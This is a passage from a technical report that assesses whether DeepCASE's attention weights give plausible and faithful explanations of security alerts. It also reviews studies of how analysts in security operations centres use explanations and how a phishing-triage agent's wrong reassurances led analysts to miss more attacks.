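DeepCASE adds up its attention weights for each type of event. Teuwen and colleagues compared these totals with the expert's using cosine similarity, where aₖ and bₖ are the two totals for event type k:

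similarity = Σₖ aₖbₖ / (√Σₖ aₖ² × √Σₖ bₖ²)

A similarity of 1 means the totals are in the same proportions, and 0 means the two sides picked entirely different types of event. In an invented example, the expert gives port scans and failed logons a total of 1 each and web requests a total of 0.

| DeepCASE's weight on port scans | On failed logons | On web requests | Similarity to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
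| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

In the third row, DeepCASE misses one of the two relevant types completely and still scores 0.71.

About a quarter of DeepCASE's vectors were identical to the expert's, and about half had a similarity of 0.75 or higher. On the unfiltered data, about 30% had a similarity of 0.25 or lower, and Teuwen and colleagues suggest that DeepCASE's explanations of these alerts are incorrect.

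Some of the perfect scores may have been unavoidable. If all the events in a context are of one type, such as ten copies of the same alert, DeepCASE's total weight for that type is 1 regardless of the individual weights, and the similarity is 1 as long as the expert considers any of the events relevant. Teuwen and colleagues don't report how many contexts were like this, or how well equal weights would have matched the expert, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement is due to attention.

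### Do experts agree with each other?

A second expert from the SOC scored a random 11% of the same contexts. About 40% of the two experts' vectors were identical, more than 60% had a similarity above 0.8, and about 20% were below 0.4. Teuwen and colleagues considered this agreement high enough to use the first expert's scores as the standard. But because they judged that the experts agreed with each other only about as much as DeepCASE agreed with the first expert, they drew no strong conclusion about the explanations.

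According to the published figures, the experts agreed with each other somewhat more than with DeepCASE. Over 60% of the experts' vectors passed a cut-off of 0.8, while only about half of DeepCASE's passed the easier cut-off of 0.75. Still, if two experts in the SOC disagree sharply on a fifth of the contexts, a low score for DeepCASE doesn't prove that its highlights are unreasonable.

The experts had the most trouble when no event in the context was relevant. DeepCASE's weights must sum to 1, so it always highlights something, while an expert can give every event a 0, which makes the similarity undefined because the formula divides by zero. To avoid this, an expert has to decide how to distribute attention among irrelevant events. One might spread it evenly and another might put it all on the least irrelevant event. With three types of event, these two vectors have a similarity of only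 0.58, although both experts consider every event irrelevant. If DeepCASE's own totals were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it would score 0.71 against the first expert and could score 0.12 against the second.

Such contexts may have been common among the replayed attacks, because the replayed traffic appeared in the SOC's systems as a new device on the network, with no earlier alerts.

### Most incident alerts had no verdict to explain

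On the unfiltered data, DeepCASE left 99.2% of the incident alerts for an analyst to classify. In an average run, it classified about five incident alerts itself and wrongly labelled three of them as harmless.

Teuwen and colleagues then simulated the SOC practice of switching off noisy detection rules. The table gives averages over five runs for the unfiltered data and for three increasingly strict filters.

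| Filter | Ordinary alerts in the test data | Incident alerts left unclassified | Incident alerts correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 million | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Light | 3.4 million | 98.4% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 218,000 | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Strict | 78,000 | 28.3% | 71.7% |

These rates are probably better than a SOC could expect, because Teuwen and colleagues copied some incident alerts from the test data into the training data, which would otherwise have contained no incidents. They did this for every filter, so the filters can still be compared.

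DeepCASE therefore gave no verdict for the weights to explain for nearly all incident alerts in the unfiltered data. The paper doesn't specify whether the comparison with the expert includes unclassified alerts, but it almost certainly does, since excluding them would leave about five alerts in each run on the unfiltered data. So the 30% of poor matches are mostly cases that DeepCASE would have passed to an analyst. A poor match does less harm in these cases than it would beside an automatic verdict, although the analyst might still see the highlights.

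Agreement with the expert also improved when the noisy rules were off, more so with the strict filter than with the light one. One likely reason is that the context has room for only 10 to 20 events, so a noisy rule can push relevant events out. Filtering also leaves fewer types of event, which could raise the similarity even if the attention layer got no better at picking relevant ones. Teuwen and colleagues ran control experiments to separate such causes for classification, but not for the explanations, because the experts would have had to score new contexts for every run.

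### Plausible, but is it faithful?

Teuwen and colleagues measure what they call the correctness of the explanations, which this report calls plausibility. The expert judged which events were relevant to an alert. The study did not measure faithfulness, because the expert had no information about which events the network had used, and nobody removed or replaced a context event to test whether DeepCASE's output depended on it.

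An explanation could be unfaithful despite a high similarity, because DeepCASE's last layers can give an event with a small weight more influence than one with a large weight. A low similarity doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful either. DeepCASE learns its weights by predicting the next event, while the expert was judging relevance to an investigation, so some disagreement is likely even if the network works perfectly.

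### Do highlights help people judge a model?

Even a faithful highlight is of little use unless it helps people decide when to rely on a model. Akula and Zhu tested this with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in machine learning. Their result is often relevant to attention displays, but the "attention" in their title means heatmaps over photographs. Five methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, produced the heatmaps. The network they explained, VGG-16, identifies birds and has no attention layer.

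They assigned each person at random to one of nine groups. Everyone first saw photographs with the network's predictions. One group saw nothing else, five groups also saw heatmaps, and three saw other kinds of explanation. Akula and Zhu then asked them to predict whether the network would be right or wrong, and computed

justified positive trust = share of the network's correct answers that the person expected to be correct

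justified negative trust = share of the network's wrong answers that the person expected to be wrong

Their measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of positive and negative trust. This is sensible because blind trust doesn't score well on it. If the network is right on 8 of 10 photographs and a person expects it to be right on all 10, positive trust is 100% but negative trust is 0%.

None of the five heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations. Explanations that named the concepts that mattered, such as stripes, did help, as did *counterfactual* explanations, which describe what change to the input would have led to a different answer. People rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three alternatives. Ratings of confidence and understandability did not differ significantly.

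The participants were students looking at birds, and an analyst knows far more about logs than they did about neural networks. The finding also covers methods that a developer might use to check attention weights, so it isn't specific to the weights themselves. It suggests that replacing unfaithful highlights with faithful ones may not be enough. A counterfactual explanation of an alert could be "without the two failed logons, the score would have been 1.8 instead of 9.2", and a developer who has run a replacement test already has the lower score.

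### Analysts who rarely opened the explanation

Few security researchers test their explanations on users. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and selected 75 studies to classify. Of the studies they reviewed, 58% aimed to support the people who use a model, but they found user studies in only 14% of cases. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there are still few empirical studies of how trust signals affect analysts' decisions.

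In one of the rare field tests, from 2022, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added explanations to a working classifier of malicious files at a large company (*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*). The display listed the ten most influential features according to TreeSHAP, using red for those that pointed to malware and green for those that pointed to a harmless file.

The team of 11 analysts seldom looked at the explanations. Over 79 days, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, of which the analysts promoted 17 for deeper investigation. They opened the older explanation display for two of the nine alerts promoted before the new display was introduced, and the new one for two of the eight promoted afterwards. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust and satisfaction. These numbers are too small to show whether explanations improve decisions.

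Part of the reason was practical, since the display was in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training. Nyre-Yu and colleagues think a more basic reason was that the analysts wanted to know whether a file was malicious, and they could find out faster by examining the file itself than by working out why one of many detection tools had flagged it. The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in why it flagged files, because finding its mistakes was part of their job.

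In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners and found a similar division. They showed each person four sample explanations, including a list of the most important features and a selection of an object's past events. The second resembles what attention over context events would provide. Practitioners thought highlighted features could help them understand a model and check whether it was correct. But they also wanted help with the incident itself, such as information they could act on and links between the current event and earlier ones. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts.

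More recent surveys report much the same needs. Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, found that many security professionals had little or no experience with tools such as SHAP and LIME, though they liked the idea of confidence scores, links to known attackers and lists of contributing features. (The survey received 236 responses, but an unstated number were AI-generated and had to be discarded.) Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, say the main barriers include weak integration with existing tools and explanations that don't match the concepts analysts work with.

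DeepCASE avoids some of these problems because it highlights security events that analysts already know by name. It also shows these events when the operator has to label a cluster. This makes operators more likely to look at the weights, so it is more important that the weights aren't misleading.

### When a reassuring explanation is wrong

Suppose a detector flags the U66 logon because of two failed logons a few minutes earlier, but the display shows most of the attention weight on a successful logon from C17693 the day before. An analyst would see that U66 has used this computer before, conclude that the alert was a false alarm, and close it. The highlighted event is real and the reasoning is sensible, but the analyst has overlooked the failed logons that the score depended on.

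The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the wider problem *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The best measurement of it among security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), an experiment by Microsoft on its own AI agent. The agent judges whether emails that employees have reported are malicious and gives a short written reason.

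Bono recruited 167 professional analysts to judge 25 emails each. One group of 52 worked without the agent. Another group of 56 could see the agent's verdicts and reasons, and knew that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For instance, he changed the verdict on a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 to "not malicious" and attached the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. This explanation was convincing but had no connection to how the agent had judged the malicious email.

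| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| "Not malicious", right | Correctly judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Judged a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Malicious", right | Correctly judged it malicious | 88% | 82% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. False reassurance made analysts miss far more attacks, while false alarms had little measurable effect.

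Following the agent was still a reasonable strategy under the experiment's scoring rules. The agent gave each analyst 19 correct "not malicious" verdicts and one wrong one. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on the 19 harmless emails, or about four more correct answers per analyst, and fell by 29 percentage points on the malicious one, or 0.29 more missed attacks per analyst. A correct answer earned one point on a harmless email and four on a malicious one, so analysts gained about 4 points and lost 1.2. Following the agent would become the worse strategy if a missed attack were more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which could easily be the case in a SOC.

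The result doesn't transfer directly to attention. Analysts saw the verdict and the reason together, so the verdict alone may have caused most of the effect. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the group with the agent saw the emails classified as malicious before the rest, while the other group saw them all in random order. A detector that raises an alert has already flagged the event as suspicious, so an analyst who closes the alert because of a highlight is going against its verdict. DeepCASE is closer to the study when it labels a new sequence low-risk and the highlighted events seem to justify the label.

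If attention displays had an effect of the same size, the harm would depend on how often they were wrongly reassuring. If they were wrongly reassuring for one in ten real attacks, analysts would miss about 3 more attacks in every 100, and for one in two, about 15 more. Teuwen and colleagues' comparison can't be used to estimate this rate, because a highlight can match an expert's judgement perfectly and still be unfaithful, and such a highlight is the most likely to convince an analyst.

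According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. Attention displays are poorly suited to such checking because an analyst can open a highlighted logon and confirm that it happened, but can't tell whether the score depended on it without running the detector again. Showing the result of a replacement test next to each highlighted event would make that much easier to check.

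Another option is to show evidence for and against each possible conclusion without recommending one, as *ContextBuddy* (2025) does for intrusion alerts. A developer would need signed attributions instead of attention weights to do this. Asking analysts to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but *ContextBuddy* warns that this practice can make experienced analysts rely on the AI too little.

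None of these studies varied the faithfulness of an attention display to measure its effect on analysts' decisions. A developer could do so by showing analysts a mix of real attacks and harmless alerts, some with highlights that had passed a replacement test and others with equally plausible highlights that had failed it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), which compared four styles of explanation, counted how often people changed their first judgement of an alert after reading the explanation, and the same measure would suit this test. For an attention display, the most important number would be how often analysts correctly identified an attack at first and then closed the alert after seeing the highlights.
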